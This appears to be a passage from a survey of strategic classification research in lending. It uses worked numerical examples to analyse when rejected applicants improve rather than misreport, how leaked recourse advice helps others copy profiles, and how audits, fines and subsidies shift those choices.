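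It seems realistic to assume that improving and misreporting both get harder the further an applicant goes. A borrower might pay off the first debt from savings and the last one by going without a car. A small exaggeration of income may go unnoticed, but a large one has to be consistent with everything else the lender knows. Many real applicants may therefore do some of both, paying off part of a debt and concealing the rest. Calling them either improvers or misreporters would be misleading, because their qualification has risen, but by less than they reported.

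### Loans that the borrower cannot repay

A loan can hurt a borrower who defaults on it, but the best-response rule assigns acceptance the same value for everyone. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* lets that value depend on the applicant's true features, whereas most earlier work held it constant. This makes misreporting even less attractive, because a borrower who misreports takes on the loan with the same finances that led to the rejection.

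Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to one who defaults. In the running example, an applicant who is 10 points short would repay with probability 80% without improving, so the loan is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to them. Improving would raise the probability to 90% and the loan's value to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| | Payoff if acceptance is always worth 1 | Payoff if default hurts the borrower |
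|---|---|---|
| Misreport (cost 0.40) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Improve (cost 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The applicant now prefers to improve. Someone 25 points short with a 60% chance of repaying would value the loan at 0.2. Misreporting costs that person 0.55, so they would do better to leave the application unchanged.

The lemma that applicants won't combine improving and misreporting may also fail here. Its second step relies on partial improvement being useless to someone who will misreport anyway. But if default harms borrowers, paying off part of a debt protects them, and may be worth doing even when they have to misreport the rest.

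All of this requires applicants to foresee the default and care about it when they apply. A person who needs money for this month's rent may give little weight to a default two years away, and one who is too optimistic about their finances won't expect one. The original rule, in which acceptance is worth 1 whatever happens later, may describe such applicants better.

### Applying more than once

An improvement can count towards later applications, whereas applicants usually have to misreport again each time they apply. In the running example, improving costs 0.50 and misreporting costs 0.40 for an applicant 10 points short. If they apply twice and the improvement lasts, improving still costs 0.50 in total, while misreporting costs 0.80. For someone 25 points short, improving costs 1.25 once and misreporting costs 0.55 each time, so improving costs less in total by the third application.

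Improvements may also fade. If every true score drops by 10% between applications, an improver at 60 falls to 54, and returning to 60 costs 0.30. The misreporter's true score falls too, so each lie has to be larger than the last. Improving still costs less over two applications for the applicant who began 10 points short, but the one who began 25 points short now has to apply four times before improving costs less.

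*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* develops this idea into a model with a series of levels, each with a harder test and a higher reward than the last. In every period, a person takes the test for their current level and moves up, moves down or, if the result is unclear, stays. A fixed share of the person's true attribute, including any improvement, carries over to the next period, while manipulation affects only the current test.

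The paper compares a person who never manipulates with one who never improves, when the tests get harder in small steps. The first spends most of the time near the top level, while the second loses all true ability in the long run and stays around the highest level at which cheating is still worthwhile for someone with no ability. If the steps are small enough, never manipulating also gives the higher average payoff, even though improvement costs more per unit. That advantage can disappear if manipulation costs much less than improvement or the rewards are very large.

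In the main simulations, a unit of improvement costs 0.80 and a unit of manipulation costs 0.75, so improvement costs about 7% more. People also keep 90% of their attribute from one period to the next. In the running example, an extra point of improvement costs five times as much as an extra point of misreporting, so the result gives little reassurance to a lender in that position.

The simulations also include people who choose at random between improving and manipulating. The tests are less accurate when people improve occasionally than when they never improve, because an occasional real gain takes them up to levels where they can cheat. As people improve more often, accuracy recovers and their payoff rises. The proofs cover only strategies that look one period ahead, but in another simulation, a learning algorithm that planned further ahead could put more effort into improvement than into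 manipulation, especially when the steps between levels were small.

The advantage of improving depends on applying repeatedly and being able to wait. Someone who renews a credit line every year has much more reason to improve than someone who wants a single mortgage, although a better financial record may still help the mortgage applicant elsewhere.

### Misjudged odds and costs

The best-response rule also assumes that applicants weigh costs and probabilities correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of how people judge risky choices. The paper's model covers only manipulation, but parts of it can also apply to the choice between misreporting and improving.

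One part is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Lv and colleagues treat effort as a loss and by default give it 2.25 times its normal weight. In the running example, this multiplies the costs of improving and misreporting by the same number, so the boundary between them stays at 7.5 points. But misreporting now seems worthwhile only up to about 14 points, and everyone further away does nothing, so loss aversion makes these applicants more honest on the whole. The effect is worse in the uncertain example. Improving at 0.4 feels like 0.9 and misreporting at 0.1 feels like 0.225, so nobody improves, but applicants within 7.75 points still misreport.

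People also tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. Lv and colleagues represent this with a standard formula that turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 1, people see the odds correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. At γ = 0.6, a 5% chance feels like about 13%, and an 80% chance feels like 60%. In the uncertain example with improvement at 0.4, this distortion shrinks the group of improvers from those between 6 and 12 points short to those between about 9.5 and 10.6. Most of those who no longer improve now misreport, because they overestimate the low chance that a lie will succeed and underestimate the higher chance that improvement will.

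The last part of the model is the *reference point*, a person's rough idea of their own chances, against which they judge the result. Lv and colleagues suggest that loan applicants who think they are just below the threshold tend to make small adjustments, while those who think they are far below it tend not to try. Some people may also adjust more than necessary because they fear rejection. Applications would then cluster less tightly just above the threshold than the standard game predicts.

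Lv and colleagues tested how much such biases could affect a classifier's accuracy. On a credit dataset, a classifier designed for fully rational applicants was 76.1% accurate when the simulated applicants were rational and 69.5% accurate when they were biased. A classifier designed to account for the biases was 82.4% accurate on the biased applicants. The simulated biases came from the same theory as this second classifier. The results therefore show how much accuracy a lender could lose by assuming applicants are rational if the theory is right, but they are not evidence that real applicants behave this way.

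## How advice to rejected applicants helps others misreport

Applicants can weigh improving their features against misreporting them only if they know which features the lender would accept. Most lenders keep this secret. According to *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), credit scoring formulas are closely guarded, partly because defaults could surge if applicants learned to manipulate them. A recourse recommendation reveals some of this information, and the applicant who receives it can share it with others.

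Apple, for example, runs a program called Path to Apple Card for some of the people it has refused a credit card. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2026) quotes an online comment by one of them, who had to pay off an old card and cut other card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. A reader in a similar position can now pay down their own debt to that level or, if the lender doesn't check, falsely report that they have.

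Accepted applicants also share their details online, but a recommended profile is usually more useful to copy because it lies just past the threshold. In the running example, suppose that nobody outside the lender knows that 60 is enough, and the only accepted profile anyone has shared has a score of 85. For an applicant with a true score of 10, copying that profile would cost 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05, which is more than acceptance is worth. Once somebody shares advice to reach 60, misreporting costs the same applicant 0.80 and becomes worthwhile.

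### A lender that chooses whom to advise

In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen and colleagues model this leak in four steps.

1. The lender trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible and keeps it secret.
2. It works out the cheapest successful improvement for each rejected applicant and decides which of them to tell.
3. Each accepted profile and each recommended profile becomes public with probability p. Together, the public profiles form the *revealed set*.
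4. Rejected applicants look at the revealed set and act.

Applicants who have received advice use the best-response rule to choose between improving, copying a public profile and doing nothing. Those without advice can only copy or do nothing. Copying is always misreporting here, because the applicant claims another person's features.

The lender gains 1 from every loan that a borrower repays and loses 1 on every default, so it wants to maximize true positives minus false positives. A borrower who repays with probability q is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. Suppose an improver repays with probability 60% and a misreporter with probability 30%. The lender gains 0.2 on average from the improver and loses 0.4 on the misreporter, so advice that produces one of each leaves it worse off.

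Advising applicants to make only the smallest change needed for approval benefits the lender especially little. It takes them just past the threshold, where the chance of repayment under an accurate classifier is barely above 50%, so applicants who improve only that much are worth almost nothing to the lender. The bank in Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's model has more to gain because it doesn't limit its advice to the smallest change.

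Chen and colleagues conclude that, without regulation, a lender with this payoff will often withhold advice from most rejected applicants and sometimes from all of them. An earlier version, *Transparency Through the Lens of Recourse and Manipulation*, likewise finds that a rational lender frequently advises only a small fraction. The lender may prefer to advise people whose recommended changes it can easily verify. Withholding advice can also backfire, because some applicants who aren't told how to improve their features will misreport them instead by copying an accepted applicant.

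### Why the choice is hard to compute

Suppose the lender wants to advise two of three rejected applicants, all of whom would follow the advice. The advice will become public, and other applicants will copy it.

| Advice given to | Others who would copy it |
|---|---|
| Ana | Dan, Eva, Finn |
| Ben | Dan, Eva, Gus |
| Cara | Hal, Ida |

Advising Ana and Ben produces four misreporters, because Dan and Eva would copy the advice given to either. Advising Cara and one of the others produces five, even though Cara's advice attracts the fewest copiers on its own. The lender therefore has to compare combinations of applicants, and even with 100 applicants there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50.

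Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They show that a fast method for this problem would also solve minimum k-union quickly, which is already known to be NP-hard. The task in minimum k-union is to choose k sets that together contain the fewest different elements. These sets are much like the lists of copiers in the table.

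They also prove that the expected number of misreporters is *submodular*, meaning that each further recommendation adds no more misreporters than it would have added to a smaller set. Ben's advice adds three misreporters by itself but only Gus if Ana already has hers. The same happens when publication is uncertain. If the lender has given out m recommendations that an applicant would rather copy than improve, the chance that at least one becomes public is

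1 − (1 − p)^m.

For p = 0.7, this is 70% with one such recommendation, 91% with two and about 97% with three. A lender whose rule has mostly leaked therefore loses little more by advising other people.

Submodularity often makes a hard problem easier to solve approximately. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez had found that choosing a limited number of explanations is NP-hard too, but that the lender's payoff in their model is submodular. The payoff also never falls when the lender adds an explanation, because applicants don't know what advice others receive. These two properties guarantee that a greedy method, which keeps adding the best next explanation, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible payoff.

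Chen and colleagues drop that assumption and write that standard techniques can still find an approximate answer. This seems optimistic, because the 63% guarantee applies to maximizing a submodular quantity, whereas their lender wants to minimize the number of misreporters. In the table, a greedy lender would start with Cara and end with five misreporters instead of four.

### More advice and fewer improvements

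Chen and colleagues simulated the game on three datasets, with classifiers that predicted whether a law student would pass the bar exam on the first attempt, whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a German borrower would avoid default. For each dataset, they ran 100 simulations with random costs and different samples of people, and set the probability of disclosure at 0.7.

As the lender advised a larger share of rejected applicants, the share who improved generally fell and the share who misreported rose. Other disclosure probabilities gave similar results. The trend appeared at every level of recourse subsidy, although generous subsidies led many more applicants to improve. The effects often differed by race, gender or age.

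Advice can reduce improvement. A recommendation helps one person improve, but once public, it gives every rejected applicant another profile to copy. This makes lying easier, so some people who would have improved lie instead.

The result also depends on how Chen and colleagues count improvers. Their formula counts anyone whose best option is to work toward a public profile, even if the lender hasn't advised them, so applicants can improve by following an accepted applicant's example before the lender gives any advice. The model itself has a stricter rule, under which only advised applicants can improve. With that rule, the share improving would be zero when the lender advised nobody, and it could not fall from there. The finding therefore fits places where people can already see what a successful application looks like, and it may not hold where rejected applicants don't know what to change.

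The costs in these simulations are random, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Chen and colleagues also assume that anyone who shares a recommendation reveals the complete profile that the lender would accept. But the advice in the Apple Card comment covered only debts, so a reader with a different income could not be sure the same debts would be low enough.

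### The price of opacity

The lender in Chen and colleagues' model sets its rule without accounting for misreporting, so applicants can use any information about the rule to get approved by misreporting. By contrast, a lender that raises its threshold to account for misreporting needs qualified applicants to know how far they are from meeting it.

Suppose that people with a score of 60 or more are qualified, but the lender sets the threshold at 70 because anyone would find it worthwhile to inflate their score by up to ten points. If the lender publishes the new threshold, qualified people between 60 and 70 inflate their scores and get in, while people below 60 don't try because they would need to add more than ten points.

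Now suppose the lender keeps the threshold secret and everyone guesses 68, two points too low. Applicants between 60 and 68 raise their scores to 68, and those between 68 and 70 think they have already passed. The lender rejects them all, even though they are qualified. Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone guesses 72, those between 60 and 62 give up, but the rest aim for 72 and pass.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines the *price of opacity* as

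err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the lender's rule, f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it, and err is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to the rule named second. The price is certain to be positive if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice as large as the error rate under the public rule. Secrecy can correct at most the errors that the lender would have made anyway, so beyond that point the new errors must outnumber the corrected ones. The price can also be negative, when wrong guesses happen to keep unqualified applicants out.

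The paper tests this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Simulated applicants tried to work out the rule from other people's features and results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when they saw only a few examples, and by about 4 when they saw 4,096. One simulated applicant would have been approved with her true features, but the lender had rejected all but one of the contacts she learned from, so she changed her features unnecessarily and lost the loan.

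These figures describe a lender that designs its rule as if applicants were well informed but keeps them uninformed. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses would lose less, though according to the paper, knowing those guesses exactly is unrealistic. The experiment also used Prosper's own risk scores as the correct answers, so it did not measure whether borrowers defaulted.

Secrecy can also increase mistakes when a decision-maker keeps revising its rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to an average of past classifiers, much as students look up last year's admission cutoffs. The weight on each past classifier shrinks by a factor γ every round. In the worst case, hiding the current classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which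 is 10 for γ = 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one.

One likely reason for the first multiplier is that applicants keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has corrected them. These bounds assume that applicants only manipulate and that some classifier would make no mistakes. They show that secrecy does not always protect against gaming, though it may still help a particular lender.

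### Openness with checks, and partial openness

A lender that can detect lies risks less by explaining its decisions. In *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022) simulate 100 people whose true and declared features are each between 0 and 1. A bank gives rejected applicants precise or vague feedback about its threshold, and they can then improve their features or, with less effort, lie about them.

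When the feedback was precise and detection was weak, people near the threshold exaggerated just enough to pass, and the bank approved more people who would not repay. Vague feedback led to fewer such approvals because some people overestimated the threshold and gave up, while others exaggerated too little to pass.

In this model, the chance of detecting a lie of size f is f^(1/φ), where a higher φ means better detection. For a lie of 0.2, the chance is 0.8% at φ = 1/3, 20% at φ = 1 and 58% at φ = 3. Barsotti and colleagues first compared precise and vague feedback at φ = 1/3, so small lies were rarely caught. With effective detection, precise feedback no longer increased the number of bad approvals. Couto and colleagues similarly find that recourse can lead all adapting applicants to improve when the institution offering it also detects cheating.

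Barsotti and colleagues also find that imitation reduces bad approvals. Their imitators partly follow the average behavior of other people, including those too far from the threshold to try, rather than copying a successful profile. An imitator near the threshold therefore tends to exaggerate too little to pass. On a forum full of accepted profiles, imitation would probably increase bad approvals.

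A decision-maker can also disclose part of its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) give the example of a firm that tells candidates its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Cautious candidates prepare for both, which is easiest for those who are already good at both. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the best policy generally lies between full openness and full secrecy, and *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) also identifies cases where partial disclosure is best.

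The benefit in the interview example depends on candidates preparing for the worst case. A candidate willing to gamble would study one topic and hope it is the one tested. The uncertainty can also mean more work for good candidates, because adding another possible test never reduces the effort needed to be sure of passing.

### When a lender gains by offering recourse

Even if nobody shares or copies advice, a lender may not profit from giving it. Olckers and Walsh study a lender that uses a score to estimate the probability p that an applicant will be profitable. The lender can accept the applicant, reject them, or accept them only if they complete a requirement, such as reducing a debt. Completing the requirement makes any applicant more valuable to the lender. The requirement also filters applicants, because profitable ones find it at least as easy to complete, on average, as unprofitable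 ones.

In their worked example, the lender gains 1 from a profitable applicant and loses 1.5 on an unprofitable one. Without recourse, it accepts everyone with p of at least 0.6, the point where p − 1.5(1 − p) reaches zero. With recourse, it follows a different rule:

| Probability that the applicant is profitable | Decision without recourse | Decision with recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.362 | reject | reject |
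| 0.362 to 0.6 | reject | set a requirement |
| 0.6 to 0.661 | accept | set a requirement |
| 0.661 and above | accept | accept |

At p = 0.5, accepting everyone would lose the lender 0.25 per applicant, so the lender instead sets the toughest requirement available. Only 22% of profitable applicants and 16.4% of unprofitable ones complete it, so most people who receive the offer still get no loan. Completing the requirement raises an applicant's value to the lender by 0.42, so the lender earns 0.5 × 0.22 × 1.42 − 0.5 × 0.164 × 1.08, or about 0.07 per applicant.

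Applicants between 0.6 and 0.661 are worse off than before, because the lender would have accepted them outright. Just below 0.661, only about 28% of profitable applicants and 24% of unprofitable ones complete the requirement. Advice to rejected applicants therefore looks better if one counts only people the lender would otherwise have rejected.

The lender would stop rejecting people altogether only if some requirement made even unprofitable applicants worth accepting, or was so demanding that no unprofitable applicant completed it. As we would expect from this model, Apple does not offer its program to everyone it refuses.

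Olckers and Walsh treat every completed requirement as genuine. An earlier version of their paper, *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), linked the incentive to offer recourse to how easily applicants can manipulate the process. If unprofitable applicants could easily fake a debt reduction, the requirement would neither improve them nor filter them out, and the lender would have much less reason to offer recourse.

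If a rival lender accepted people with p = 0.63 outright, presumably few of them would spend months meeting another lender's requirement. Olckers and Walsh leave open whether competition would protect such applicants or lead to more offers for those below 0.6. *Algorithmic Lending, Competition, and Strategic Provision of Preapproval Tools* studies a related question, why one of two equally accurate lenders might let consumers find out in advance whether they would get a loan while the other does not.

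A lender with a fixed number of loans has another reason to limit its advice. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that if many rejected applicants reach the old threshold, the lender has to raise it, and some who followed the advice still don't get a loan. Jabbari's method therefore chooses both whom to advise and what score they should aim for. The method doesn't account for misreporting, but applicants who misreported their features to match a recommended profile would also take some of the loans and could push the threshold up further.

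### Legal duties to explain a rejection

The lender in Chen and colleagues' model can withhold advice because it has no duty to explain its decisions. Real lenders have some duty to do so. The American notice that Ustun and colleagues described in 2018 must give the principal reason for a refusal. A reason such as "too much debt" would tell applicants which feature to change but not by how much, so it would also be of little use to a copier.

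Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez wrote in 2020 that people in the European Union who were subject to fully or partly automated decisions already had a legal right to an explanation, though the rules may have changed since. A general description of the factors would reveal little about the threshold, whereas a counterfactual explanation would reveal a profile that the lender accepts.

A duty to give reasons does not require lenders to offer every rejected applicant a route to acceptance. Olckers and Walsh suggest studying a mandate to offer one, perhaps with a limit on how demanding the requirements can be, but they warn that lenders might respond by screening applicants more strictly at the start. In Chen and colleagues' model, such a mandate would also put more profiles into circulation, giving the lender more reason to check what applicants report.

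## Audits, fines and subsidies

A lender can discourage misreporting by checking some applications, or encourage improvement by paying part of the cost. Estornell and four colleagues analyze both in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, assuming that applicants know the lender's rule and what they would have to change to be approved.

### When an audit makes improving the better choice

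The lender first announces an *audit policy*, which sets the probability of auditing each application, given what that application and all the others report. It can carry out only a fixed number of audits on average. Each audit reveals the applicant's true features, and an applicant who fails loses the acceptance and pays a fixed fine.

Let a be the probability of an audit for an approved report, v the value of acceptance and C the fine. A misreporter gains v but loses v + C with probability a, so misreporting pays v − a(v + C). Improving pays v − c_R. An applicant therefore improves if both of these hold:

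- c_R ≤ a(v + C), since otherwise misreporting would pay more;
- c_R ≤ v, since otherwise giving up would pay more.

Suppose the lender has 20 audits for 100 approved reports, the fine is 1 and acceptance is worth 1. The limit is then 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4. At 0.05 a point, applicants up to 8 points short improve. Everyone further away misreports, because a lie still pays 0.6 on average. (Lying has no cost here apart from the risk of an audit, whereas the running example also charged 0.01 a point.)

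| Audits per 100 approved reports | Fine | Highest recourse cost worth paying | Largest shortfall | Applicants further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 points | misreport |
| 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 8 points | misreport |
| 20 | 3 | 0.8 | 16 points | misreport |
| 50 | 3 | 1.0 | 20 points | do nothing |

In the last row, misreporting would cost 2, so nobody does it. But applicants more than 20 points short give up instead of improving. No audit policy can make the applicant with a score of 35 improve, because improving would cost 1.25 and acceptance is worth only 1.

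If acceptance is worth v before improving and v′ afterwards, the first limit becomes a(v + C) + v′ − v. For the borrower 10 points short whom default would harm, the loan is worth 0.6 now and 0.8 after improving. With 20 audits and a fine of 1, the limit is 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52, just enough to justify a recourse cost of 0.50. Improving can also make acceptance less valuable, since credit may matter most to people with little money. If a higher income cuts the loan's value from 1 to 0.8, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.2 with the same audits and fine.

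### One audit rate for every approved report

Estornell and colleagues prove that the lender does best by spending its whole audit budget on approved reports and auditing each with the same probability. Auditing rejected reports is a waste because nobody lies to be rejected. A misreporter can claim whichever approved profile the lender is least likely to audit, so only the lowest audit rate deters misreporting.

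Suppose half of the 100 approved reports show scores below 65, and the lender audits 30% of these and 10% of the rest. It still does 20 audits, but misreporters now claim a score of 65 or more. Their chance of an audit is then 10%, so people improve only if their shortfall is at most 4 points, down from 8.

A single rate is also easy to apply, since the lender doesn't need to know how much it costs each applicant to improve. But the proof assumes that every approved profile is equally easy to fake. In the running example, claiming a score of 80 costs 0.20 more than claiming 60. With a fine of 1, the lender could audit reports at 60 up to 10 percentage points more often than reports at 80 before any misreporter would gain by claiming the higher score. A lender in that position should audit borderline reports more often than the theorem suggests.

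The audit rate also depends on how many people misreport. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants either qualify already or can improve for less than 0.6, and the other 50 could improve only at a cost above 1. The lender has 30 audits and the fine is 1. If everyone in the second group misreports, each approved report has a 30% chance of an audit, so a lie has an expected cost of 0.6 and is worth telling. If none of them misreports, the 30 audits cover only 50 reports, so a lie has an expected cost of about 1.2 and no one gains by being the first to misreport. Either situation can persist under the same policy. Estornell and colleagues plan for the situation with the most misreporting and prove that the best policy for it is also the best for any other. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a later study of audit policies, takes a similarly pessimistic approach.

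Proxy gaming is a more serious problem, because the model treats every real change as an improvement. Suppose an applicant 15 points short of 60 could make up the difference by opening unused credit accounts at a cost of 0.35. With 15 audits per 100 approved reports, misreporting costs 0.30, so the applicant lies and the lender has a 15% chance of finding out. With 20 audits, misreporting costs 0.40, so the applicant opens the accounts instead. The applicant is no more likely to repay, and the lender can no longer stop the loan by auditing the report.

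### Profit and recourse as aims

A lender might choose its audit policy to maximize profit, or to maximize the number of applicants who prefer improving to misreporting. Estornell and colleagues prove that both aims lead to the same policy when the budget and the fine are fixed.

The lender can't see true features, so it can't target its audits at the applicants whose lies would cost it most. In effect, it controls only the audit rate. Raising the rate moves some people from misreporting to improving, and each of them becomes at least as valuable to the lender as before, because an approved improver brings a profit or breaks even, while an undetected misreporter brings an expected loss. The highest rate the budget allows is therefore best both for the lender's returns and for getting applicants to improve instead of misreport.

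Estornell and colleagues conclude from this that a selfish lender's actions benefit the population as much as those of a lender trying to help it, but this is true only in a narrow sense. They also prove that applicants' average payoff falls as the budget or the fine rises, because misreporting becomes less rewarding while the reward for improving stays the same. By that measure, applicants would do best with no audits. The case for auditing has to rest on the lender's losses and on benefits the payoffs may leave out, such as the harm a borrower avoids by not defaulting.

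The agreement also depends on a fixed budget. A lender that paid for each audit out of its profits would stop auditing once another audit cost more than it saved, even if further audits would lead more people to improve.

### Why fines peak at middling enforcement

Applicants pay total fines equal to the number of audits, times the share of audited reports that are false, times the fine. Increasing the number of audits reduces the share that are false. Suppose 100 rejected applicants have recourse costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, acceptance is worth 1, the fine is 1, and all approved reports come from these applicants.

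| Audits | Improve | Misreport | Total fines | Total spent on improving | Applicants' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 8 | 2 | 82 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 32 | 52 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Total fines peak at 25 audits, where half of the applicants still misreport and the lender catches a quarter of those who do. At 50 audits nobody pays a fine, but applicants are worse off overall because they all pay to improve. Total fines also rise and then fall as the lender raises the fine. With 20 audits, they are 12 when the fine is 1, 16 when it is 2, and zero when it is 4. Estornell and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that rise and fall in the same way for any distribution of recourse costs, as long as acceptance is worth the same to everyone.

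They then simulated the game on four datasets, using logistic regression and small neural networks as the lender's model. Three were the law school, adult income and German credit data that Chen and colleagues later used, and the fourth contained loans from LendingClub, an online lender. Acceptance was worth 1 to everyone in the law school and income data. In the two credit datasets, it was worth more to people with less income and savings. Some simulations held the fine at 1 and varied the number of audits, while others allowed one audit for every ten applicants and let the lender choose the fine.

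Average fines rose and then fell in both kinds of simulation. Applicants' highest recourse cost exceeded their highest fines, as in the table, and the lender's profit rose with the number of improvers. The pattern therefore holds with realistic mixtures of applicants, but the simulations can't establish how many audits a real lender would need. The simulated applicants followed the best-response rule exactly, and their recourse cost was just the distance between their old and new features.

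A lender that could choose any fine would seem to want a very high one. To prevent this, Estornell and colleagues charge the lender γ for each unit of the fine, which represents public anger or pressure from regulators. When acceptance is worth the same to everyone, the best fine maximizes

n·F(B(v + C)/n) − γC,

where n is the number of applicants, B is the number of audits and F(k) is the share of applicants with a recourse cost of k or less. For the 100 applicants above and 20 audits, each additional unit of the fine makes 20 more people prefer improving, until the fine reaches 4 and there is nobody left to persuade. The best fine is therefore 4 if γ is below 20, and zero if γ is above 20. A less even spread of costs could give an answer in between.

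The paper again finds that both aims lead to the same choice, but this formula values each additional improver at 1. A lender that earned much less from each improver would presumably tolerate less public anger and set a lower fine, so the agreement between the aims seems to depend on the units.

Fines may also have a legal limit. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes earlier work by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk in which the penalty can't exceed a fraction of the value of what the applicant receives. If the fine were capped at half the value of acceptance, 20 audits per 100 approved reports would make it worthwhile to improve by up to 6 points, compared with 8 for a fine of 1.

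### Splitting a budget between audits and subsidies

A lender can spend part of its audit budget on subsidizing recourse, for example through educational material on personal finance, as Estornell and colleagues suggest. In their model, spending b of the budget B on subsidies multiplies everyone's recourse cost by s(b), where s(0) = 1, and leaves B − b for audits. When acceptance is worth v to everyone, the best split can be derived in four steps.

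1. With n approved reports, the chance of an audit is (B − b)/n.
2. An applicant prefers improving to misreporting if s(b)·c_R ≤ (v + C)(B − b)/n.
3. Dividing by s(b) gives c_R ≤ [(v + C)/n] × (B − b)/s(b).
4. Only (B − b)/s(b) depends on the split, so the lender should make it as large as possible.

Without a subsidy, this quantity equals B. A subsidy therefore helps only if it cuts recourse costs by a larger share than it takes from the budget, that is, if s(b) < 1 − b/B. For example, a subsidy that uses half the budget must cut recourse costs by more than half.

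The paper illustrates the result with s(b) = 1/(b + 1). The lender then maximizes (B − b)(b + 1), which peaks at b = (B − 1)/2, so the lender spends nearly half the budget on subsidies. With a budget of 20 audits, the lender spends 9.5 on subsidies, which reduces recourse costs by about 90%. If there are 100 approved reports and the fine is 1, applicants improve if they are up to 44 points short, compared with 8 points when the whole budget goes to audits.

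This large gain comes from assuming that spending the price of one audit on subsidies halves everyone's cost of improving. If halving the cost instead takes the price of h audits, then s(b) = 1/(1 + b/h), and the best subsidy is (B − h)/2, or zero if h is at least B.

| Audits' worth of spending that halves recourse costs | Best subsidy | Audits left | Share of recourse cost still to pay | Largest shortfall at which people improve |
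|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10% | 44 points |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 40% | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 67% | 9 points |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 8 points |

Educational material costs about the same for ten readers as for a thousand, so it fits a formula in which a single expense helps everyone. But it probably wouldn't make a large debt much easier to pay off. Paying part of the debt directly would help more, though the cost would grow with each applicant who accepted.

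Subsidies can get some applicants to improve when audits alone can't. For the applicant with a score of 35, a 40% subsidy would cut the cost of improving from 1.25 to 0.75. This applicant would then improve if there were enough audits to make lying cost more than 0.75.

Once lenders can subsidize improvement, profit and recourse can require different policies if acceptance is worth different amounts to different people. Estornell and colleagues prove that the two aims no longer agree in general. To see how this can happen, suppose the lender has 20 audits for 100 approved reports, the fine is 1, and spending half the budget on subsidies halves recourse costs. The highest recourse cost, before any subsidy, at which people improve is then:

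| Value of acceptance before and after improving | All spent on audits | Half spent on subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 |

The subsidy leads some borrowers who gain from being safer to improve, but others stop improving because they need credit less once they have more money. If more borrowers start improving than stop, the subsidy increases the number of improvers. If those who stop would default on much larger loans, the lender makes more money by spending everything on audits.

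### Subsidies from someone else

Chen and colleagues, whose lender may withhold advice, consider subsidies that a government or another outside body could pay for. Their example is the microloan program of the US Small Business Administration, which combines small loans with financial training. A subsidy α lowers the recourse cost to (1 − α)c_R and leaves the misreporting cost unchanged. An applicant who would otherwise misreport or give up starts to improve once α exceeds

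1 − min(1, c_M)/c_R.

In the running example, an applicant 15 points short faces a recourse cost of 0.75 and a misreporting cost of 0.45, so the subsidy has to cover more than 40% of the recourse cost. This threshold rises to 56% for an applicant 25 points short and 70% for one 60 points short. A subsidy available to everyone would also go to applicants less than 7.5 points short, who would have improved anyway.

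Chen and colleagues prove that, if the public profiles stay the same, a larger subsidy never reduces the number of people who improve. It also raises the lender's profit if both costs increase with distance and one overtakes the other only once.

Another theorem concerns the extra cost of improving when the lender withholds advice. If the closest public profile has a score of 65 rather than 60, applicants who improve must gain five unnecessary points, which costs them 0.25. A 40% subsidy reduces this to 0.15. But the calculation leaves out what the funder pays, so part of the saving is a transfer from the funder to applicants. Chen (2024) states in *Learning and Socially Responsible Decision-Making with Strategic Feedback*, a thesis with a longer version of the study, that the analysis does not address how much money it would take to cut recourse costs by a given amount.

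The simulations are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues label the size of the subsidy, α, inconsistently. They formally define 0 as no subsidy and 1 as free improvement, and they describe the main results that way. But they also call values of 0.4 or less strong subsidies and values of 0.6 or more weaker ones, which makes sense only if α is the share of the cost that applicants still pay. Their proof about the lender's profit also multiplies the recourse cost by α instead of 1 − α.

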